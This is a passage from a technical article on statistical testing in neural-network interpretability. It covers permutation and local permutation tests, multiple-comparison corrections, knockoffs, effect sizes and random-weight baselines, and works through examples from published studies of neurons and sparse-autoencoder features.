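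*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of position surviving this shuffle. Jiang trained small models on artificial tasks, including tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and then trained probes to read the correct answer from the hidden state. As a control, Jiang swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs and trained new probes on the mismatched labels. The control probes still got the nesting depth right about 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for blind guessing among the 11 possible depths. The 24% matches what position alone can predict, since the brackets always start unnested. The original probes reached 100%, so they must have used more than position.

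This is a sound way to find out how much a probe can learn from position. But Jiang used only ten shuffles, so the test cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

Rotation can test position if the researcher shifts each sequence by a different random amount, but a single short sequence is not enough. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) computes a p-value from every possible rotation of a sequence, so the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the sequence's length. For 16 positions this is 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Two such sequences have 256 combinations of rotations, enough to reach significance at that threshold.

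Rotation also assumes that the start of a sequence could just as well have been its middle. The same paper points out that trends violate this assumption, because rotation joins the end of the sequence to its beginning. In a transformer, early activations depend on little context and may vary more than later ones, so a rotated sequence may look unlike any real one. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids the join by sliding a longer series past a shorter one, but the test has to be stricter to guarantee its error rate. With 100 shifts in each direction and a cut-off of 0.05, the unshifted value must be among the top 5 of 201 instead of the top 10, which halves the test's power to detect a real effect.

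Small rotations are also a problem for neurons whose activations change slowly, such as those that respond to topic. According to *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a small shift leaves such a signal almost unchanged, so the shuffled data still contain part of the effect. This makes a real response harder to detect.

The best way to separate token from position is usually to shuffle only among occurrences of the same token, or only among places at the same position. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test, and it works for any confounder that divides the data into groups. A token that occurs only once contributes nothing, because there is no other occurrence to swap it with. If the confounder is very detailed, such as the three preceding tokens, most groups have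 a single member and contribute nothing for the same reason.

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that handles detailed confounders by making some shuffles more likely than others, so that each label tends to land where it would plausibly occur. The test needs an estimate of how likely each label is given the confounder, and errors in this estimate can produce false positives. For tokens, a language model could supply the estimate, since it predicts each token from the preceding ones.

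The choice of shuffle can reverse a conclusion. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used 21 models from five families to test whether measures of how much a model shares between languages predict its performance across them. When they shuffled scores over all the models, two of the measures had p-values of 0.0001. When they shuffled only within families, one p-value rose to 0.014 and the other to 0.405. The second measure had mostly reflected differences between families.

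### A tiny p-value for the wrong label

The 90/10 example shows how misleading the wrong shuffle can be. The neuron in that example outputs 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2 regardless of the token, but token A usually comes first. A researcher might sample one place from each of 1,000 unrelated inputs, so that the observations are independent, and get the same proportions, with 450 places at each position holding the usual token and 50 holding the other.

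The token again appears to explain 64% of the variance. A standard test uses a ratio called F, which compares the variance between tokens with the variance within them and is about 1 when the token makes no difference. Here

F = 0.64/(0.36/998) ≈ 1,774

and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Shuffling over all places leads to the same conclusion. With 9,999 shuffles, none would come close to 64%, and the p-value would be 0.0001, the smallest possible.

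Shuffling within each position instead gives a p-value of 1, because all 500 activations at position 1 are 1 and all 500 at position 2 are 0, so no shuffle changes anything. Shuffling within each token, which tests position, gives 0.0001 again. Together, these results correctly identify a position neuron.

The first test was calculated correctly. Token and activation are associated in these data, and the p-value rules out chance as the reason. It cannot rule out confounding. More data would only increase F, to about 17,774 with 10,000 observations, and make the p-value smaller.

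A p-value of 1 does not rule out a response. For example, if token A is at position 1 in every input, even a neuron that detects A would get a p-value of 1 for the token, because there are no other tokens at that position to compare with A.

### Thousands of tests at once

Researchers rarely test just one neuron. In a one-layer model with 512 neurons, a vocabulary of 50 tokens and inputs of 16 positions, testing every neuron against every token and position takes 512 × (50 + 16) = 33,792 tests. If no neuron responds to anything, about 1,690 of these tests will be significant at 0.05.

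The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With 33,792 tests, the cut-off is 0.05/33,792, or about 0.0000015. A permutation test with B shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so each test needs at least 675,839 shuffles for any result to pass. Testing each neuron only twice, once for all tokens together and once for all positions together, reduces the number of tests to 1,024 and the minimum number of shuffles per test to 20,479.

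Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a different goal, which is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that passes, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. For five tests:

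| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Number accepted** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Benjamini–Hochberg accepts 0.032 even though it is above its own limit, because 0.035 passes.

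Holm's method helps most when there are few tests. Jiang used it for eight comparisons of a different kind, which tested whether removing a probe's direction from the hidden state did more damage than removing each of 500 random directions. These comparisons did not test the labels. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.016 after multiplying by eight, so the comparisons could reach significance. With 33,792 tests, Holm's method hardly differs from Bonferroni. Even after 1,000 significant results, its p-value threshold is only 3% higher than Bonferroni's.

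### Knauer and Rodner's neuron–concept test

Tests based on a formula need no shuffles, but they require stronger assumptions. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used such a test with a Bonferroni correction to look for neurons similar to a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The model was TabPFN, which has 2,304 neurons and makes predictions from tables instead of text. The data were records from a hospital emergency department, and the concepts were diagnostic codes.

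Each pair of neuron and code received two scores. The first, surprisal, is high if few neurons have as much mutual information with the code. The second, selectivity, is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that belongs to one code. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner tested the pair with the best combination of scores:

| Prediction task | Code | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
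|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The neuron in the last row has the highest possible surprisal, yet its corrected p-value is 1.00. The correction multiplies the smaller of the pair's two p-values by 2 × 2,304 × the number of codes. The neuron ranked first for surprisal gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/2,304. Multiplying this by the correction factor gives twice the number of codes, which is always above 1, so surprisal can never be significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

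The formula for the selectivity p-value treats a neuron's scores for different codes as independent. Knauer and Rodner list this as a limitation because codes belong to a hierarchy, neurons share layers, and some codes have little data. The two significant results are therefore weak evidence of neurons that respond to a single concept. Even if the p-values are correct, a neuron with a selectivity of 0.73 is far from responding to only one code.

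### Comparing every neuron with the best chance result

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neurons respond similarly. The maximum-statistic test takes this similarity into account. For each of B shuffles, the researcher shuffles the labels, applies the same shuffle to all the neurons and records only the highest score. The corrected p-value for a neuron is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffles whose highest score equals or exceeds that neuron's score with the original labels.

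*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains why controlling the highest chance score is enough to control false positives across all the tests. At least one false positive occurs exactly when that score passes the cut-off. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.001, whether there are 10 tests or 33,792.

The scores must be on comparable scales. A difference in average activation varies more by chance for a rare token than for a common one, so rare tokens would produce most of the highest scores in the shuffled data and make it harder for common tokens to pass the test. Dividing each score by its standard deviation over the shuffles reduces this problem. Tokens and positions need different shuffles, so they need separate tests, each with a cut-off of 0.025.

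Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, replaced the earlier formula with this kind of test. They moved all the codes in a patient record together, which preserves the hierarchy. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significant, and neither congenital malformations nor transport accidents appeared among the best pairs. They also used a newer version of TabPFN and left out codes with fewer than 100 records, so the study did not directly repeat the first one. The new test still assumes that records are exchangeable, although some patients visited the department more than once.

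When a search covers many units, the best score can be high by chance. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,024 attention heads in Mistral 7B for those that arrange demographic groups the way the groups' answers to opinion surveys do. When the groups were shuffled, the best head could still reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. Without shuffling, the best heads reached 0.45 to 0.74, and each was significant for its type of group. But the head with 0.74 scored only 0.59 to 0.63 when Robbani chose heads on part of the data and measured them on the rest. A maximum-statistic test can show that the best score is not due to chance alone, but it does not correct the score for the inflation caused by selecting the best head.

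In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied the test to about 32,000 features extracted from Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, though much larger than GPT-2 small. They gave the model 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes, and collected 100 answers to each. They then compared the 1,633 introspective answers that used words such as "consciousness" with 1,994 practical answers. The largest difference in a feature's average activation was 31.55. When they assigned answers to groups at random 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

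The test's weakness is that it shuffles single answers. The hundred answers to one prompt have much in common, so they are not exchangeable with answers to other prompts. If a feature responds to one prompt's subject, it adds very little to the shuffled differences, because random assignment spreads that prompt's answers over all the groups. Shuffling whole prompts would be a fairer test, and 40 prompts can be split into two groups of 20 in about 138 billion ways. The chance differences would then be larger. The observed difference is 22 times the chance average, so it may well remain significant, but the published p-value doesn't establish this. It also doesn't show whether the feature responds to introspection or to some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

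### False discoveries and knockoffs

A researcher who wants a list of candidate neurons for further tests may accept some false findings and can then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which needs far fewer shuffles. Suppose 1,000 of the 33,792 tests have effects so strong that no shuffle matches them. The p-value limit for these tests is 0.05 × 1,000/33,792, or about 0.0015, so 675 shuffles per test are enough instead of 675,839.

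*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the procedure on tests of language models' preferences and describes its guarantee as a bound on the expected number of false findings, which is at most 50 for 1,000 findings. This is an average over repeated studies, so a single list could contain more. The guarantee also requires tests that are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. A stricter version holds for any dependence, but with 33,792 tests its p-value limits are about 11 times lower.

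A false finding here is one with no association in the data. The position-1 neuron in the 90/10 example would therefore count as a true finding for token A, so a list with a false discovery rate of 5% could consist almost entirely of confounded labels.

Knockoffs are another way to control the false discovery rate. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but is built without using the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from the originals and the copies together. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, its copy is as likely as the original to get the larger weight. The number of copies whose weights exceed their originals' by a given margin therefore estimates how many originals exceed their copies by that margin through chance.

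Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs on features extracted from Pythia-70M, a model that is small enough to count as a small transformer. The labels were positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at a target rate of 10%. For each feature, the score was the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's, and selected features scored at least 0.158. The rule requires

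(1 + number of features at or below −0.158)/129 ≤ 0.1

so at most 11 copies can have won by that margin.

The method handles correlated features better than separate tests do, because it measures what each feature adds to the others. However, two nearly identical features may both fail the test, since neither adds much to the other.

The knockoff method's guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Fan, Gao and Lv (2023) call this a key assumption in *ARK* but also cite extensive evidence that knockoffs work well with estimated distributions. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that the false discovery rate can rise by a factor of about e^ε, where ε measures the mismatch between the assumed and true distributions. With a mismatch of 0.5, the rate could rise from a target of 10% to about 16.5%.

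Enkhbayar built the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, but extracted features are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of inputs. The copy of such a feature is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell from the original, which violates the requirement that the two be interchangeable. ε is then infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. The method may still have worked, but nobody has verified that it met the paper's 10% target for these features.

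Two of the paper's claims are also too strong. It suggests reporting that "at most 10%" of the 129 discoveries are false, but the method limits only the expected share. It also cites the large difference between selected and rejected features (1.79 standard deviations) as evidence that the selection is meaningful. However, it calculates this difference from the same scores it used to select the features. If those scores were normally distributed noise, choosing the top quarter would produce a difference of about 2.7 by the same calculation.

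### Why effect sizes matter more in large samples

With enough data, almost any neuron will show a significant response to almost anything. In a trained network, the position term **w**·**p** always varies at least slightly across positions, so the hypothesis of no response is nearly always false. Whether a test detects that variation depends mainly on sample size.

Suppose the label "the" explains 0.1% of a neuron's variance in samples of different sizes, and the observations are independent:

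| Observations | p-value | 95% interval for variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0% to 0.88% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01% to 0.26% |
| 100,000 | About 10⁻²³ | 0.06% to 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | About 10⁻²¹⁹ | 0.09% to 0.11% |

The p-value changes greatly while the effect stays the same. The intervals are more useful, because even the first one rules out a "the" detector. With the 5 million tokens that Voita and colleagues used, a label explaining 0.0005% of the variance would be significant after Bonferroni correction for 33,792 tests.

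Dependence within texts makes real samples less informative than these figures imply, but the conclusion still holds. None of the shuffles corrects for repeated contexts. If a thousand texts open with the same start token, a rotation test counts the activation on that token as a thousand separate pieces of evidence about position 1.

A claim about a neuron should include an effect size and an interval. For a token detector, the best effect sizes are sensitivity and precision, because a neuron can respond perfectly to one spelling of a word even when token identity explains only a small share of its variance. For a positional neuron, the share of variance explained by position, corrected for small samples, is suitable. To find the interval, a researcher can bootstrap whole documents and take the middle 95% of the results. If the neuron was chosen for its high score, the interval must come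 from new documents.

It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, because results that lead to different conclusions could have the same p-value. Suppose a researcher will call a neuron positional only if position explains at least half of its variance. An interval of 55% to 61% supports the label, one of 3% to 5% rules it out, and one of 40% to 60% means that the researcher needs more data.

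### When every input has been run

Running a five-digit model on all 100,000 possible inputs leaves no sampling error. If the last digit explains 0.05% of a neuron's variance at the last position, that figure is exact when all inputs are equally likely.

A permutation test will still produce a p-value, here about 0.0000001. Randomly assigning the same activations to the inputs would give the digit an average share of only 0.009%, and very rarely as much as 0.05%. The p-value compares the neuron with a random assignment of its activations. It does not measure whether other inputs would give the same result, because there are none. The effect is also trivial, despite the small p-value.

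Sampling error returns if the claim is about all models trained in the same way. Each trained model is then one observation, however many inputs it has run. Suppose position explains more variance than token, averaged over all neurons, in each of five models trained from different random starting weights. If neither had an advantage, position would explain more variance in any one model with probability 1/2, and in all five with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. With four models, even perfect agreement would give a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is not significant at 0.05. Comparing the trained models with untrained ones would instead test whether training produced the response.

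## Untrained networks as a baseline

A significant permutation test shows that a neuron's activation is associated with a token or a position, but not that training produced the association. Neurons in an untrained transformer, whose weights are random, also respond to tokens and positions. To claim that a response was learned, researchers therefore have to compare it with the responses in an untrained network.

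### Why random weights respond to tokens and positions

Before training, a model's embeddings and weights are usually drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. A token's embedding is the same every time the token occurs, so a first-layer neuron's token term, **w**·**e**, has one fixed value for "the" and another for "title". In a model with position embeddings, the position term, **w**·**p**, also has a fixed value at each position. Every neuron therefore responds more strongly to some tokens and positions than to others by chance.

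The strength of these preferences depends on the starting scales. Let σₑ and σₚ be the standard deviations of the numbers in the token and position embeddings, and |**w**|² the sum of the neuron's squared weights. The token term then has a variance of about |**w**|²σₑ² over the vocabulary, and the position term has a variance of about |**w**|²σₚ² over positions. If we ignore attention and the nonlinearity, position explains this share of the variance:

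|**w**|²σₚ² / (|**w**|²σₑ² + |**w**|²σₚ²) = σₚ² / (σₑ² + σₚ²)

The neuron's weights cancel, so the split between token and position is roughly the same for all neurons in the layer. If the token and position embeddings start at the same scale, each explains about half of the variance. If the position embeddings start at half the scale of the token embeddings, position explains 20%. With equal scales, adding a ReLU with no bias lowers the token and position shares to about 43% each, and the interaction between them explains 15%.

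In a model with few tokens and positions, the split varies by chance between untrained neurons. With 50 equally common tokens and 16 positions, about 95% of them would have a position share between 27% and 67%. If a trained neuron in such a model has a position share of 60%, a permutation test with enough data will give the smallest p-value it can, even though about 12% of untrained neurons would have a share at least that high.

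Untrained neurons can also score high on mutual information. If token and position embeddings have equal scales and the vocabulary is large, an untrained neuron's firing frequency at a given position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its average score is then ln 2 − ½, or 0.193 nats, nearly four times the 0.05 cut-off that Voita and colleagues used. Even with position embeddings at half the scale of token embeddings, the score is about 0.07. The cut-off alone would label most neurons in such a layer as positional.

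The shape of a neuron's response across positions is better evidence of training. Untrained position embeddings are unrelated to each other, so a neuron's firing frequency jumps at random from one position to the next. Voita and colleagues describe neurons that fire over long, unbroken ranges of positions, and the oscillatory ones appeared only late in training.

The token-detector rule also separates trained neurons from untrained ones fairly well. With a bias of zero, an untrained neuron fires on about half of the vocabulary, so five tokens cannot account for 95% of its firings unless the vocabulary is tiny.

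### How much attention changes the split

Ignoring attention is a large simplification. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* derives the variance of the attention output in an untrained model without position embeddings. The model's hidden states have 768 dimensions and its initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, as in GPT-2. Its attention is almost uniform, so the output at position m is close to an average over m tokens and has a variance of about 0.094/m. The token embedding has a variance of 0.0004, so the attention output has the larger variance for the first 235 positions.

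These figures imply that the current token explains about 14% of the variance in a first-layer neuron's input at position 10, 30% at position 100 and 68% at position 512, and that context explains the rest. The current token would explain more of the variance in a model that starts with smaller weights in its attention layers.

Attention also gives untrained models information about position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, studied six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. They compared each token's hidden state with those of two earlier tokens and checked whether the nearer token's was more similar, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. After the first layer, the nearer token's was more similar in 97% to 99% of comparisons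 in untrained models, compared with 80% to 95% in trained ones. By the sixth layer, the figures were at least 99% for untrained models and 76% to 85% for trained ones.

Training therefore weakened this positional signal. The pattern disappeared when Zuo and colleagues made the starting weights ten times larger than usual. They measured whole hidden states, but any neuron that reads them through random weights will pick up some of the same signal.

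### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem and demonstrates it on BERT with random weights.

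The demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over each sentence, found the main directions in which the averages varied, and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, to imitate the salmon study, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

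A simple probe trained on the same hidden states also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This can happen because a random network still gives each token its own vector. The average over a sentence therefore keeps some information about its words, and words like "awful" are a good guide to sentiment.

The paper addresses this by comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself. For each version, the researcher gives the network new random weights, repeats the whole analysis (including training a new probe) and records the score. The p-value formula is the same as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffles, so twenty random networks can be enough for a p-value below 0.05.

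The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings much better | The final layers significantly better |

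BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the result on that task. Averaging over a sentence favours information about individual words, which random networks preserve. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, and a test with more sentences might have detected that advantage.

In the geography task, the randomised networks kept their trained embeddings. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. By the end the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the randomised scores, but that figure is large mainly because the random networks all scored nearly the same.

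Comparing a network with fully randomised ones still leaves some such artefacts, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that it leaves none. A cut-off of 0.05 accepts 5% of these artefacts, so testing every neuron still requires a correction for multiple tests.

A single trained neuron can be compared with all the neurons in the same layer of a randomly initialised network. Neuron 212 in the random network does not correspond to neuron 212 in the trained one, but neurons in an untrained layer are interchangeable, so each random copy of GPT-2 small provides 3,072 comparison neurons per layer. Several random networks are better than one because neurons in the same network share embeddings and are not independent. If a researcher picked the trained neuron for its high score, the fair comparison is with the highest-scoring neuron in each random network.

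### Token-specific features in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder makes token-specific features even easier to find in untrained networks. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used one on a one-layer transformer whose trained weights they had shuffled within each weight matrix. The autoencoder produced many features that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them.

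Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the hidden states of five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model before its first training step;
- a model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
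- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control that replaced the embedding with fresh noise each time a token occurred.

A large language model then described 100 features per autoencoder and used each description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, so this score is more informative for the models covered here than the paper's title suggests.

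Heap and colleagues also measured how token-specific the features were, using the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. This is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and 1.39 nats if it is spread evenly over four. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. It was also generally lower in random models, which means their features were generally more token-specific.

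This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an untrained neuron fires on half of the vocabulary, because the autoencoder has learned to find sparse features. Each token has its own vector in a random network, and the autoencoder can learn to pick that vector out. A single-token feature is therefore weak evidence of learning in the transformer, much weaker than a single neuron that passes the token-detector rule. The entropy also covers only each feature's top examples, so it can miss weaker activations on other tokens.

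Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* argued that single-token features explain the similar scores, because "activates on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to write and check. This explanation fits the entropy results. One commenter showed a feature that responds to position and claimed that a random transformer would not have one. This needs testing, because the hidden states of random transformers do contain information about position.

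In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the transformer. They kept those parts fixed and trained only the rest, on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. High scores therefore don't show that the autoencoder found the right features, but the experiment did not test whether the transformer learned them.

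### Choosing a baseline

Random weights are only one possible comparison. The alternatives keep different parts of the trained model, so they answer different questions:

| Baseline | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Did the response require training? |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Also the embeddings | Did it require more than trained embeddings? |
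| One layer reset | All other layers | Does it depend on what this layer learned? |
| Activations rotated | Total variance in the layer | Is it concentrated in single neurons? |
| Inputs permuted | Each neuron's distribution of activations | Is there any association with the input? |
| Earlier checkpoints | The same neurons in the same training run | When did it appear? |
| Other training seeds | Architecture and data | Does it recur in other models? |

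There are several ways to randomise all of a network's weights, including restoring the starting weights and drawing new ones at the trained weights' scale. Heap and colleagues found that networks randomised at the trained scale resembled trained models more than networks with the original starting weights did. Scale also affects the split between token and position. If training leaves the token embeddings at twice the scale of the position embeddings, neurons in a network randomised at that scale have a token share of about 80%, even if the share was 50% before training. A trained neuron with a share of 80% would then differ from neurons in the starting network but not from those in the rescaled one, even though training did change its response by changing the embeddings.

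Rotation replaces each neuron's activation with a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer, chosen so that the total variance stays the same. If two neurons have equal variance, and one depends only on the token and the other only on position, a 45-degree rotation turns them into two mixtures, each with a 50% token share and a 50% position share. If the trained neurons have much more extreme shares than the mixtures, the individual neurons are meaningful units. Rotation cannot test whether the layer contains information about position. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions in BERT as a similar baseline.

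After the first layer, a neuron can inherit a response from its input. Resetting only that neuron's layer to new random weights tests for this. If neurons in layer 3 respond to "title" as strongly with random weights as with trained ones, the response comes from earlier layers.

### Matching neurons between models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues used several of these baselines together in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). They ran the same set of about 10 million tokens through two language models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they were looking for neurons that recur across models.

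This rule has no minimum correlation, so some matches will occur by chance. To estimate how many, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the places in one model's data before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but the activations no longer lined up with the other model's inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

If all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a match by chance, or some 18,000 in a pair of models the size of GPT-2 small. The actual number is much lower, probably because neurons within a model resemble each other and many of them have the same closest counterpart.

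Untrained networks provide a separate check, because they receive matching inputs but have learned nothing. The paper counts matches between two Pythia models with different random seeds at several points in training:

| Model | Neurons | Before training | After 1,000 steps | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 |
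| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 |

Before training, the smallest model has about 10% as many matches as it has at the end, and the largest has 2%. Most matches therefore require training, but the baseline matters most for the smallest models. An early checkpoint can't replace the untrained network here, because the two largest models had far more matches after 1,000 steps than at the end.

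The shuffle breaks the alignment of both tokens and positions. Two neurons that fire only at position 1 would match in the real data but not after shuffling, even if neither responded to any token. Swapping whole texts of equal length, as in the previous section, would keep the positions aligned and show how many matches depend on position alone.

Neither baseline tests the paper's claim that matched neurons become more selective as models grow. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity from each neuron's output weights, checking whether the neuron strongly affects the scores of a few possible next tokens or weakly affects those of many. Their measure, excess kurtosis, is zero for a bell curve, which is roughly what random output weights would give. It rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. This is evidence about the tokens a neuron promotes, and a neuron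 can promote a few tokens without detecting any.

### Responses that existed before training

A response can be real even if an untrained network also has it. If an untrained neuron fires on "the" and not on "title", swapping the words will change its activation, so the token causes the response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about parts of speech. The layers that did no better than random networks still contain part-of-speech information, and much of it comes straight from the token embeddings.

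A trained model can also use responses that training did not create. Zhong and Andreas, cited by Heap and colleagues, trained only the embeddings of random transformers and found that the models could still learn algorithmic tasks. The models' answers depended on neurons whose weights stayed random.

Some of the structure present before training also survives it. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* reports that in a model trained on web text without position embeddings, the variance of the lowest layer's attention output still shrank with position, much as it had in the untrained model. The higher layers no longer followed this pattern.

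A neuron could have a token share of 50% both before and after training but prefer entirely different tokens, so equal scores do not prove that its original response survived. To check, a researcher can compute the neuron's average activation on each token at the first and last checkpoints of the same run, then correlate the two sets of averages. A correlation near 1 means training kept the original response, and one near 0 means training replaced it with another of similar strength.
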